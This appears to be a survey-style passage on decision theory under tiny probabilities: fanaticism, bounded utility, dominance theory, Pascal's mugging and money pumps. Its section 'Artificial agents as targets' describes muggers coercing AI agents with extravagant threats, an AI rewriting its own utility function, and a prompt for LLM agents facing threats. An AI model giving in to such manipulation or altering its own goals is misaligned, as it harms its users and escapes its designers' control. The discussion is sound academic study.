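Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timid theories make choices depend on distant events in strange ways. Suppose we can create a vast number of lives if one unlikely event occurs, or a smaller number if another event occurs that is a trillion times less likely. The first option is obviously better. Now suppose the likelier event would also create some lives in a distant galaxy, whatever we do. The second option now gives a very slightly higher chance of any new lives at all. In some cases like this, a timid theory must deny that the first option is better.

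Under dominance theory, the first option dominates when we ignore the distant galaxy but not when we include it. This can happen only because the same event determines what happens in both places, since adding independent noise never removes dominance.

Russell turns the idea into a simpler argument for fanaticism. In a small example with one 10% state and ten 9% states, one option saves one life for sure, and the other has a 10% chance of saving 11. A separate lottery determines how many lives there are in a distant galaxy.

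| | 10% | 9% | 9% | … | 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | 1 |
| Long shot | 11 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |
| Distant lives | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 10 |
| Sure thing + distant lives | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 11 |
| Long shot + distant lives | 11 | 1 | 2 | … | 10 |

With the distant lives included, the long shot dominates. For example, it has a 91% chance of a total of at least 2, compared with 90% for the sure thing, and a 10% chance of 11, compared with 9%. If the distant lives are irrelevant to the choice, the long shot must also be better without them. By the same reasoning, with a million distant prizes instead of ten, a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000,001 lives is better than saving one for sure.

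Russell doesn't find this persuasive. The argument relies on separability, which is inconsistent with dominance, as we saw with the lotteries W, X and Y. The argument needs separability only for prospects with finitely many outcomes, but it is hard to find a reason to accept only that restricted version. If distant lotteries matter in some cases, we should be less sure that they don't matter in this one. Russell adds that general separability, together with dominance and a few other assumptions, implies that fanaticism is false.

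### What the agent would learn

Wilkinson's favourite argument is about the ancient Indus Valley civilization, which archaeologists know less about than ancient Egypt. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism and denies that a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives is better than saving one life for sure. The argument then has four steps:

1. The person is unsure how much value the Indus Valley civilization contained. If this uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution with a scale of at least a million lives, a long shot with a large enough prize dominates the sure thing in total value. The person must therefore prefer the long shot.
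2. With years of research, the person could find out the exact value.
3. Adding a known amount of value to every outcome shouldn't change which option is better. So whatever the research revealed, the person would conclude that the long shot is no better than the sure thing.
4. The person must therefore prefer the long shot now, while knowing that any discovery would remove the preference.

Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. Dominance theory is open to the objection but, as with Methuselah and the box, it would still permit the long shot after the research. Tail discounting of total value is also open to it, but would require the person to choose the sure thing after the research if the threshold is above one in a million. Bounded utility avoids the objection by rejecting step 3, so on that view the facts about the Indus Valley can change which option is better.

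Russell replies that fanatics also have preferences that they know they would lose if they learned more. Step 4 assumes that if A is not better than B given each possible answer to a question, then A is not better than B. Lin's St Petersburg tickets are a counterexample. Before she learns the other ticket's result, swapping her ticket for that one plus $100 is better. Once she learns the result, swapping is not better, whatever the result is. Given dominance, the principle behind Wilkinson's objection is therefore incompatible with fanaticism.

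As with separability, a weaker principle supports fanaticism. Russell proves that fanaticism about gains or fanaticism about losses must be true if we accept all of the following:

- the sure-thing principle for finitely many cases
- stochastic dominance
- the claim that adding a known background doesn't change a ranking
- the claim that enough value or disvalue in one place can make up for a change in another
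- the claim that a fair toss between a good outcome and a bad one is always good, bad or neutral overall

The reason is roughly that a utility function can't be bounded both above and below if adding the same known amount of value to every option never changes how it ranks them. If it has no lower bound, for example, the agent will accept a substantial sure loss to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough loss.

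The dominance ranking satisfies every assumption on the list except the last, since it doesn't rank many tosses between good and bad outcomes. Russell calls the ranking's rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted" because it doesn't rank a fanatical gamble below the safe option either.

Russell takes no side on fanaticism and concludes that all the consistent views are very strange. The arguments for fanaticism are still strong for someone who already has a reason to restrict these principles to finite cases, such as a defender of unbounded utility who rejects infinite mixtures to avoid Christiano's contradictions. The arguments are much weaker for someone who accepted the principles because they seemed true without exception.

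### Why no theory can avoid fanaticism everywhere

The choices so far have mostly been between a sure thing and a long shot, but Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that real choices usually involve a small change to a probability that is already substantial. For example, someone who votes might give up an hour of television they would have enjoyed whoever won, in order to raise their candidate's chance of winning from 50% to very slightly more. People who dislike fanaticism will probably dislike it here too.

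Tarsney therefore considers a general form of *anti-fanaticism*. It says that for some sure improvement and some small probability, an agent must always prefer the improvement to moving that much probability, or less, from a worse outcome to a better one. This must be true however far apart the outcomes are and however likely each already was. Tarsney shows that the requirement conflicts with three principles:

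- If an agent prefers each prospect in a series to the one before, it does not prefer the first to the last.
- If one outcome is better than another, the agent prefers getting the better one for sure.
- Any outcome could be better. (For the version about losses, any outcome could be worse.)

The proof works for any small probability, but 25% makes it easier to follow. Suppose an agent always prefers one extra life for certain to moving 25% of the probability to a better outcome. The table gives the number of lives in four equally likely states.

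| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Prospect 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Prospect 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Prospect 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Prospect 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The baseline has 0 lives in state 1 and 5 in every other state. Adding one life in every state gives prospect 1, while raising state 1 from 0 to 5 gives prospect 0, and the agent prefers prospect 1 to prospect 0. By the same reasoning, it prefers each later prospect to the one before it. But prospect 4 is certain to have one life fewer than prospect 0, so the agent must also prefer prospect 0 to prospect 4, which makes its preferences cyclic.

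The cycle is longer when the ignored probabilities are smaller. Tarsney notes that an agent who ignores differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵ might have no cycle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps. A longer cycle is less of a practical problem, but the preferences are still inconsistent.

Ordinary bounded utility satisfies all three principles, so it must sometimes favour small shifts in probability. Under the ratio function with k set at a billion lives, the agent prefers saving 2,000 lives for sure to a one-in-a-million chance of a future with a quadrillion lives. But if that future already has a 90% chance, the agent would rather raise its chance by one in a million than save the 2,000. This is because the 2,000 lives add almost nothing in the likely case, where utility is already close to its bound. Tail discounting also gives full weight to a tiny change in a middling probability, because neither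 outcome lies wholly in the part it ignores.

Tarsney describes a rule that does satisfy general anti-fanaticism. It compares two prospects percentile by percentile and ranks the first above the second if the second does better over only a small enough range of percentiles. The rule leads to cycles like the one in the table, so it is a non-transitive response to Beckstead and Thomas's paradox.

The proof doesn't show that fanaticism is true. But if preferences must also be complete and transitive, the same table implies a weak form of it, on which tiny shifts in probability must win for some baselines. Theories with bounded utility already have this implication. Tarsney suggests that opponents of fanaticism should instead allow incomplete preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

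Dominance theory without noise is one such view. It ranks prospect 0 above prospect 4 and leaves every other pair in the table unranked. An agent can avoid trading down to prospect 4 by treating each choice as settling its preference between the two options. Once it holds prospect 3, it is committed to ranking prospect 3 at least as high as prospect 0, and therefore above prospect 4.

### What each approach must accept

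An agent that extends expected value must accept all the devil's swaps. Beckstead and Thomas show, without assuming expected utility, that it must also reject a very plausible principle. By recklessness, we can choose a prize so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than some sure payoff, then another so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the first prize, and so on. A game that offers each prize with its probability is better than every prize in it. So the agent can't accept both statewise dominance and the principle that A is better than B if A is better than every possible outcome of B.

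If infinite payoffs are possible, any chance of one is better than any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilization almost certain that infinite value is impossible. It could build an excellent finite utopia, but it spends nearly all its resources on researching infinite value, and continues even as success seems less and less likely.

Wilkinson responds to such objections by arguing that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results are a good reason to distrust our reactions to a 1% risk, but they don't show that the last of the devil's tickets is better than the first.

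An agent with bounded utility must refuse some excellent bets at ordinary odds. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss that gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is close enough to the bound, the agent won't accept one more second of misery on tails to raise the prize on heads to 10⁸⁰ years.

Bounding utility can also lead an agent to favour long shots. Suppose people in a utopia are almost certain that their ancestors lived equally well, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the official history is true, the world is already so good that a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost no utility. The agent may therefore prefer an option that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy is real.

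Beckstead and Thomas also make Baker's point about moral uncertainty more precise. Suppose an agent and all the moral theories it takes seriously rank gambles by expected utility, and the agent follows the theories whenever they agree. A theorem of John Harsanyi's then implies that the agent's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. If even one of the theories is reckless, the sum is unbounded, however little weight that theory has.

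An agent who uses tail discounting takes almost 14,000 of the devil's swaps before the threshold makes any difference. Near the threshold, the rule is even harder to accept for losses than for gains. The agent would prefer a risk of 10⁸⁰ miserable lives, at a probability just below the threshold, to a risk of one miserable life at a probability just above it.

Dominance theory forbids much less, so its main drawback is that it permits some clearly worse choices. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A new version saves 10,000 lives if the ticket wins, except that 1% of the time it saves only 999. The new version is clearly better, but without background uncertainty the theory permits either, because the original has a slightly higher chance of saving at least 1,000. Adding Laplace background noise with a scale of 1,000 lives is enough to make the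 new version dominate.

We can repeat the change, each time multiplying the main prize by ten and taking one more life from the unlucky case. Once the prizes are very large relative to the background, dominance no longer requires us to make the change again, even though doing so risks only one more life.

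## What each rule does with Pascal's mugger

The devil's tickets have known odds, whereas Pascal's mugger is almost certainly lying but decides how much to promise after hearing how unlikely the victim thinks the promise is to be kept.

Bostrom's dialogue shows why this order matters. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet, which holds 10 livres, and offers to pay back twice that amount the next day, then ten times. Pascal puts the chance of his keeping such a promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal still refuses because he thinks the mugger is far less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100.

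The mugger then claims magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep *any* promise, however extravagant. Pascal answers 1 in 10 quadrillion. Since that credence applies to every promise, the mugger only has to choose one large enough that handing over the wallet has higher expected utility than keeping it.

Fanaticism implies only that some finite prize would be large enough to justify the sacrifice. The mugger can promise a prize that large just by naming a number, and anyone who learns that this works can do the same.

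In Yudkowsky's version, the victim's credence falls as the claim gets more complicated, but the number of people threatened grows faster than the credence falls. In arrow notation, 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it. The threat uses four arrows. Each extra arrow adds only a few bits to the description, and each bit halves the probability.

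The mugger might do the opposite of what he says, but this possibility cancels out his promise only if the two are almost exactly equally likely. Suppose the chance that paying saves V lives is 10⁻²⁰, and the chance that it kills V people is 0.1% lower. Paying still saves V/10²³ lives on average, so the mugger can make paying worthwhile by naming a large enough V.

### Making credence shrink with the claim

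Pascal's doubts about the 20,000 livres suggest a more promising reply, which is to give larger promises less credence. If his credence in any promise of V is at most c/V, for some fixed c, his expected gain is at most c.

Such a rule is hard to justify. Yudkowsky considers penalizing hypotheses that need a lot of computation, since simulating vast numbers of people would take a lot. But the same penalty would favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop.

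The economist Robin Hanson proposed a better reason, which Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) calls a *leverage penalty*. Only a few people can be able to decide the fate of the same V people, so someone who doesn't yet know which position they occupy should assign a probability of roughly 1/V to being one of those few. This reason concerns where the agent is likely to find itself, so it doesn't simply adjust beliefs to suit the agent's values.

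The penalty needn't make people doubt that they can affect the future. Suppose the 100 billion humans who have ever lived determine the fate of 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life. *Pascal's Muggle* puts the prior probability of being in such a group at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, and someone who looks around a room on Earth quickly gets more than that.

No human could ever receive enough evidence to believe a claim about a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) of lives. In one scene, the mugger tears open the sky, and the victim still insists that the mugger's claim cannot be true. Later, a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly, but the victim rejects them because they imply that humanity could create a googolplex of people.

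The victim's choices can be more sensible than these beliefs. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the credence rises from 1/V to 10⁹/V, and paying saves a billion lives on average whatever V is. So how much the victim will pay depends on the evidence and no longer on V. Yudkowsky is uneasy about someone who hands over five dollars while almost certain that the mugger is lying. He would prefer the victim to conclude that the original probability was a mistake, but admits he hasn't fully specified how an agent should do this.

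The leverage penalty is also too weak by itself. At a credence of exactly 1/V, every promise is worth one life on average, so a victim should still pay a penny for it. If separate hypotheses promise V, V + 1, V + 2 and so on, each adds one life to the expectation and the total is infinite, as in the borderline case of the St Petersburg game. *Pascal's Muggle* therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual one for complexity. Each hypothesis then adds no more to the expectation than its complexity-based probability, and those probabilities have a finite sum. By de Blanc's theorem, a prior that achieves this for an unbounded utility function must break one of his assumptions, probably the one that probabilities don't shrink too fast.

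Another problem is that the penalty counts people, while Bostrom's mugger promises all the happy days to Pascal alone. Counting moments of experience instead would solve this for long lives, but not for a promise of a single moment of unimaginable bliss.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken, but concedes that penalizing large claims doesn't remove recklessness entirely. An agent may still take some long shots, and it may meet evidence that overcomes the penalty. The agent therefore needs a rule for choosing when its credence is tiny but the stakes are large enough to matter.

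### One promise under every rule

Suppose the mugger asks for 1 unit of value, and the agent's credence that the mugger will deliver is 10⁻²⁰, however large the promise. The agent starts with a total value of 0.

Under **linear expected utility**, paying has an expected gain of 10⁻²⁰ × V − 1, so the agent pays once V is above 10²⁰. If V is 10²², the expected gain is 99. The extensions of expected value give the same verdict because the gamble has only two outcomes.

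**Truncation at 10⁻¹⁰.** The agent ignores the promise, counts only the loss of 1, and refuses. Promising more wouldn't change this, but the mugger could change it with evidence that is more than 10¹⁰ times likelier if the promise is genuine than if it isn't. Correctly predicting 34 coin tosses would be strong enough, if the agent could rule out a trick with the same confidence. At a credence of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, an agent using outcome discounting pays for any promise above about 5 billion. An agent using tail discounting pays only above about 10 billion, because it still ignores half of the probability.

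**Bounded utility.** With the ratio function x/(k + |x|) and k = 10⁹, losing 1 unit lowers utility by about 10⁻⁹. No promise can raise utility by more than 1, so at this credence the promise adds at most 10⁻²⁰ in expected utility, and the agent refuses. It would accept a large enough promise only at a credence above about 1/k, or 10⁻⁹.

**Dominance theory.** With Laplace noise of scale ρ = 10⁹, paying dominates only if the credence is above about 1/ρ, or 10⁻⁹. The credence here is 10⁻²⁰, so the agent may refuse. Refusing dominates only if the promise is below ρ ln(1 + 10²⁰/ρ), or about 25 billion. Above that, paying gives a better chance of reaching some very high totals, so paying is also permitted, however large the promise.

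The last two thresholds are proportional to the payment, so at a credence of 10⁻²⁰, a mugger who asks for less than 10⁻¹¹ units can still make payment compulsory under either rule.

### When the mugger makes a threat

In Yudkowsky's original version, the agent can comply and lose 1 unit for sure, or refuse and accept a 10⁻²⁰ chance of losing L, which the mugger can make as large as he likes.

A utility function with a ceiling but no floor makes an agent more vulnerable to the mugger's threats than a linear one does. With the exponential function 1 − exp(−x/k) and k = 10⁹, paying lowers utility by about 10⁻⁹, while refusing lowers expected utility by 10⁻²⁰ × (exp(L/k) − 1), where L is the threatened loss. These are equal when exp(L/k) is about 10¹¹, so the agent pays once L exceeds about 25 billion. A linear agent would refuse until the threat reached 10²⁰.

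Second-order dominance has a similar weakness. It permits the agent to refuse the promise, but it requires payment once L reaches 10²⁰, because a sure loss of 1 second-order dominates any gamble whose average loss is at least 1.

The ratio function also has a floor. An agent that starts at 0 pays under threat only at credences above about 10⁻⁹, as with promises. An agent that already has 10¹² units is much more exposed:

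1. Its utility is 10¹²/(10⁹ + 10¹²), or about 0.9990.
2. Losing one unit costs about k/(k + x)² = 10⁹/(1.001 × 10¹²)², or 9.98 × 10⁻¹⁶.
3. The worst possible threat would take its utility down to −1, a loss of about 1.9990.
4. It therefore pays at credences above 9.98 × 10⁻¹⁶ / 1.9990, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

This agent has a lot to lose and hardly any use for one more unit. Even a threat to destroy only what it has is enough to make it comply at credences above 10⁻¹⁵. It will also meet large demands. If it gives the worst threat a one-in-a-billion chance, it will hand over about 2 million units to avoid it, while the agent that starts at 0 will hand over about 1.

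If an agent has x units, and x is much larger than k, the threshold is about k/(2x²), so having ten times as much makes it a hundred times lower. An agent with about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ units pays even at a credence of 10⁻²⁰. Large enough promises have the same effect on an agent in a terrible situation. If its total value is −10¹², it pays at credences above 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Dominance theory treats threats and promises alike when the noise is symmetric. The agent's known holdings don't affect the dominance ranking, because they add the same amount to every total.

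The table shows what each agent does at a credence of 10⁻²⁰. The brackets give the credence above which the agent must pay if the stakes are high enough.

| Rule | Promise | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Linear expected utility | pays (any credence) | pays (any credence) |
| Truncation | refuses (10⁻¹⁰) | refuses (10⁻¹⁰) |
| Exponential utility | refuses (10⁻⁹) | pays (any credence) |
| Ratio utility, starting at 0 | refuses (10⁻⁹) | refuses (10⁻⁹) |
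| Ratio utility, starting at 10¹² | refuses (10⁻¹²) | refuses (5 × 10⁻¹⁶) |
| Second-order dominance, no noise | may do either (never) | pays (any credence) |
| First-order dominance, noise of scale 10⁹ | may do either (10⁻⁹) | may do either (10⁻⁹) |

### Whether permission to refuse is enough

When dominance theory permits both paying the mugger and refusing, an agent needs a further rule to choose between them. If it chooses at random, it pays half the time. If it breaks ties by expected value, it pays whenever the linear agent does. If it uses the ratio function, it refuses at first but becomes easier to threaten as it gets richer. It is safe below the threshold only if its further rule favours refusing, for example by keeping what it has unless another option dominates. But an agent with that rule would also turn down many excellent gambles that dominance leaves optional.

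So the protection against the mugger comes from the further rule. Dominance theory implies only that a person who refuses has made no mistake. That may be all a human needs from it, because humans already want to refuse. But the designer of a program has to write the further rule, which brings back all the old disagreements about tiny probabilities.

Permission to refuse the mugger also depends on how uncertain the agent is about the rest of the world. Tarsney treats a spread of a billion lives as a conservative minimum and suggests that it should be much larger. If the spread were 10²¹ lives, the threshold would be around 10⁻²¹, and an agent with a credence of 10⁻²⁰ in the mugger's claim would have to pay. Tarsney accepts results like this. He argues that the case for dominance is far stronger than our intuitions about long shots, so we would have discovered a good reason to take the gamble.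 This is easier to accept for research that might prevent extinction than for a stranger who claims magic powers.

In some variants, the two are hard to tell apart. In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. The stranger's argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it, so it doesn't depend on magic. *Pascal’s Muggle* warns against calling every high-stakes appeal a Pascal's mugging, since high stakes don't by themselves imply a low probability.

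### Artificial agents as targets

Yudkowsky devised the case with artificial agents in mind. A person would dismiss the threat, perhaps without knowing what is wrong with the argument, but a program that calculates expected utilities from complexity-based probabilities would not unless someone designed it to. Yudkowsky worries that a philosopher might try the mugging on an AI as a joke, and that the threat would override everything else in its calculations. Even without a mugger, tiny differences between the probabilities of enormous outcomes would determine what the AI did.

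In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine a mugger targeting an AI that wants only to maximize the number of paperclips. The mugger claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale. A credence of 10⁻¹² would be enough to make the AI pay. Miller et al. suggest that the AI might therefore change its own utility function so that paying no longer maximized utility.

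By their own account, though, an agent makes such a change only if it expects to do better by its *current* utility function. It could expect this with threats, because a mugger who knows the agent will never pay has less reason to threaten it. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* likewise recommends committing to ignore blackmail, and says this solves the threat version but not Bostrom's. A linear agent has no reason to make itself refuse promises, since its current values favor paying.

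Even against threats, the commitment is not obviously worthwhile for a linear agent. Some muggers might carry out their threats regardless, and a tiny chance of meeting one could outweigh everything the agent gains by deterring the rest. Miller and colleagues add that blackmail is hard to define. A barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95 is not blackmailing anyone, but someone who refuses to accept less than $80 of a shared $100 in a negotiation comes close to doing so.

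*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) gives language models the role of the target. A surrogate goal is something harmless that designers make an agent care about, hoping that threats will be aimed at it instead of at what really matters. In one of the paper's default prompts, the model acts for a user who may be facing a coercive threat. The prompt tells the model to maximize expected utility and never to give in to threats that are not credible, but always to give in when refusing risks overwhelming losses and the likelihood of the threat being carried out is "sufficiently high". That condition works like a truncation threshold, except that the prompt gives no number, so the model has to decide how improbable a threat must be to be ignored.

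## Can the agent be exploited?

A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than if it had refused them all. It depends only on the agent's preferences, while Pascal's mugging requires the agent to give the mugger's claim at least a little credence.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a dean with contracts for a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. A candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because a higher rank is worth $500 to them. But they prefer assistant to full, because $1,000 is too much to give up. The dean gives them the full professorship, then charges $20 for each swap to a contract they prefer. After three swaps, the candidate has the full professorship again and is $60 poorer.

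A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that the agent finds individually favourable but that together guarantee a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing.

Philosophers use both as tests of rationality. They argue that an agent's preferences are flawed if it would pay for something it could have kept for free, even if nobody ever makes the offers. The test is fair only if the agent knows which offers are coming. Rabinowicz stresses that the exploiter need not know more than the agent.

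A candidate who foresees the dean's offers can avoid being exploited. Once they hold the assistant professorship, they stop trading, because the next swap would lead them to pay for the full professorship, which they like less than the assistant one. Gustafsson therefore changes the order. The dean first asks for $20 to go away. If the candidate refuses, he will offer to exchange the full professorship for the associate one, and if they refuse that too, for the assistant one. The candidate would accept the last offer, but they prefer the associate professorship to the assistant one, so they would take the associate one when it is offered. Refusing to pay would therefore make them an associate professor. They would rather be a full professor with $20 less, so they pay to keep the contract they already have.

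This kind of reasoning often assumes that agents expect to choose rationally even after they have chosen irrationally. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) avoid that assumption in a money pump against agents who either dislike or like bets with unknown odds.

### Swapping a finished game for a fresh one

Suppose an agent with linear utility has a St Petersburg ticket and sees the result before collecting the prize. An unplayed ticket is worth more to this agent than any finite prize, so the agent will pay 1 to swap its winnings, whatever they are, for a new ticket. This plan gives a 1/2 chance of 1, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on. The original ticket stochastically dominates the plan because it gives the same chances of 2, 4, 8, and so on. If a seller repeats the offer 1,000 times, the agent pays 1,000 in fees and has only a 1 in 512 chance of winning at least that much on its last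 ticket.

The swap doesn't guarantee a loss, because the fresh game may pay more than the old one. Russell and Isaacs give a version with a guaranteed loss. Before the result appears, the agent can pay 0.50 to avoid seeing it. A foresighted agent knows that if it looks, it will swap and end up with a fresh game minus 1. It prefers its original ticket minus 0.50, so it pays. But if it had looked and kept its prize, it would have been 0.50 better off whatever the result.

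Other rules treat the swap differently:

| Rule | Must swap | May do either | Must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear expected utility | any prize | none | none |
| Ratio utility, k = 1,000 | 8 or less | none | 16 or more |
| Tail discounting, one in a million | 16 or less | none | 32 or more |
| Dominance, no noise | none | any prize | none |
| Dominance, Laplace noise of scale 166.9 | 4 or less | 8 or more | none |

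The agent with ratio utility values a fresh game at about 9.6, so it pays 1 to swap a small prize for a fresh game but keeps a large prize. It would choose the same plan before seeing the result, so it has no reason to avoid looking at it.

Without background noise, neither the prize nor the fresh game minus 1 dominates the other, so dominance theory permits the swap every time but never requires it. With background noise, the theory requires some swaps, but no background noise can make it require all of them. If the fresh game minus 1 dominated every possible prize, it would also dominate the original ticket, which is a mixture of those prizes. That is impossible because the original ticket dominates the fresh game minus 1.

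Under dominance theory, therefore, an agent that considers each choice separately may swap after every result. But if it compares whole plans at the start, it must reject the plan of always swapping, because always keeping the prize dominates it.

### McGee's Dutch book

In 1999, Vann McGee published a Dutch book against unbounded utility in which every bet has a finite expected value. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) presents it as a series of bets on when a fair coin first lands tails.

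| | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | … | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … | |
| Bet 1 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … | 1.5 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | 0 | 0 | … | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −10 | +21 | 0 | … | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −22 | +45 | … | 0.0625 |
| Bet 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −46 | … | 0.03125 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | … | −1 |

(Bet 1 also loses 1 if the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero.)

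The expected values of the bets add up to 2, yet an agent that takes them all is certain to lose 1. An agent that takes only the first 20 will almost certainly lose 1, but it has about a one-in-a-million chance of winning 3.1 million. Each further bet roughly doubles that prize and halves its probability, so an agent that takes infinitely many bets has no chance of winning a prize.

An agent with bounded utility can't be led into a sure loss by a series of bets that each raise its expected utility. According to a commenter on *Trust in Bayes*, McGee observed that the expectation of the total then equals the total of the expectations. As the agent takes more bets, its expected utility must approach the utility of a sure loss of 1, so at some point further bets lower it. An agent with ratio utility, k = 1,000 and a starting total of 0 takes the first three bets and refuses the fourth.

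Dominance theory without noise requires the agent to take bet 1 if it is the only bet on offer, because its chance of losing is zero. It permits the agent to take or refuse any one of the later bets, which can lose, but forbids taking them all, because refusing them all is certain to be better.

### Whether binding oneself is an answer

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend agents with unbounded utility using a story about Eve. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but she must leave the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whichever other pieces she takes, she is better off also taking piece 1, because one more piece can't make a finite number infinite. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave the Garden.

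They argue that if Eve can decide about all the pieces at once, she should compare complete selections. No selection is best, because she could always improve a finite one by adding a piece, but many are better than taking everything. Likewise, an agent offered McGee's bets should see that taking them all is worse than taking none, and that taking none is worse than taking the first few.

If Eve must decide one piece at a time, she needs a way to bind herself to stop. If she has none, and her present choice doesn't affect her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues think she should take each piece. She loses the Garden because she can't bind herself, and her reasoning is not at fault. They compare her to an infinite team of advisers who each decide about one piece in a separate room. They conclude that infinite Dutch books don't show whether an agent is rational, since infinitely many good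 deals can add up to a bad one.

Gustafsson disagrees about some infinite series of offers. Suppose an exploiter keeps offering an agent more money, but will take it all back and charge a fee if the agent never stops accepting. If rationality required the agent to accept every later offer, the agent would foresee the fee and refuse at the start. So rationality can't require the agent to accept them all. This reply works because refusing one offer ends the series, so it doesn't help with McGee's bets, where the agent can take any bet regardless of what it does about the others. Even an agent that expects to take all the later bets does better by taking bet 1 as well.

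Another of Arntzenius and colleagues' examples involves only two decisions. The agent has one of two lottery tickets. If either ticket is worth $1, the other is worth $2. Otherwise, the other has a 3/7 chance of being worth twice as much and a 4/7 chance of being worth half as much, so on average it is worth 8/7 as much. The agent sees the value of its ticket and pays a cent to exchange it for the other. It then forgets what it saw, sees the value of its new ticket, and pays another cent to change back, which leaves it with its original ticket and two cents poorer.

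Arntzenius and colleagues again say that the agent made no mistake, because neither decision was irrational when the agent made it. Russell and Isaacs reply that this defence would equally excuse an agent who violates the ordinary sure-thing principle and loses money in a finite money pump. Someone who uses the defence to protect unbounded utility therefore can't also use money pumps to argue for expected utility.

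### When neither option is better

Dominance theory leaves many pairs of options unranked, which allows a different kind of money pump. Suppose an agent has a sure 100. It may trade this for a St Petersburg ticket, and then trade the ticket for a sure 99, because neither option dominates the other in either trade. The agent ends up 1 worse off. But the theory doesn't require either trade, and the agent might keep the ticket after the first, in which case the exploiter has sold a St Petersburg ticket for only 100.

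Gustafsson tries to turn this into a pump that forces the agent to lose. With the same options, it goes as follows:

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sure 99 | goes to offer 2 |
| 2 | sure 98 | goes to offer 3 |
| 3 | St Petersburg ticket | goes to offer 4 |
| 4 | St Petersburg ticket minus 1 | keeps the sure 100 |

The argument relies on a precautionary rule. The agent should not give up an option if it might end up with a worse version of that option and can't end up with anything it prefers to the original.

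1. At offer 4, the agent may choose either option.
2. At offer 3, declining might therefore lead to the ticket minus 1, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the ticket. By the rule of precaution, it takes the ticket.
3. At offer 2, the agent is therefore really choosing between 98 and the ticket, and may choose either.
4. At offer 1, declining might therefore lead to 98, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to 99. It takes the 99, although it could have kept 100 by declining everything.

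Dominance theory doesn't support the rule of precaution. Suppose the agent thinks it is 99% likely to choose the ticket minus 1 at offer 4. Declining offer 3 then gives it about a 2.5% chance of reaching 100, while taking the ticket gives it about 1.6%. Taking the ticket therefore doesn't dominate declining, so the agent may decline.

Gustafsson's defence of precaution doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do. If the agent declined the ticket and then chose the ticket minus 1, it must have made a mistake. The final choice can't be the mistake, since neither option was better than the other, so the mistake must have been declining the ticket. Whether declining was a mistake can't depend on what the agent does later, so it is a mistake even if the agent then keeps the 100. This last step is hard to accept, because an agent that declines the ticket in order to keep 100, and then keeps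 it, has lost nothing.

#### Choosing whole plans

An agent can avoid these losses by comparing complete plans and following one that no other plan dominates. In Gustafsson's pump, the possible results are 98, 99, 100, the ticket and the ticket minus 1. Only 100 and the ticket are undominated, so the agent chooses a plan that leads to one of these and sticks to it.

An agent that follows stochastic dominance never has to act against its own ranking to carry out an undominated plan. If the plan later included a dominated choice, replacing that choice would give a plan that dominates the original, which is impossible. By contrast, an agent with unbounded linear utility that plans to keep its St Petersburg prize must later refuse a swap that it strictly prefers.

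To plan, though, the agent must foresee the offers it might receive and remember which plan it chose. With 30 yes-or-no offers, there are more than a billion sequences of answers. If there are infinitely many plans, there may be a better one for every plan, as in Eve's case.

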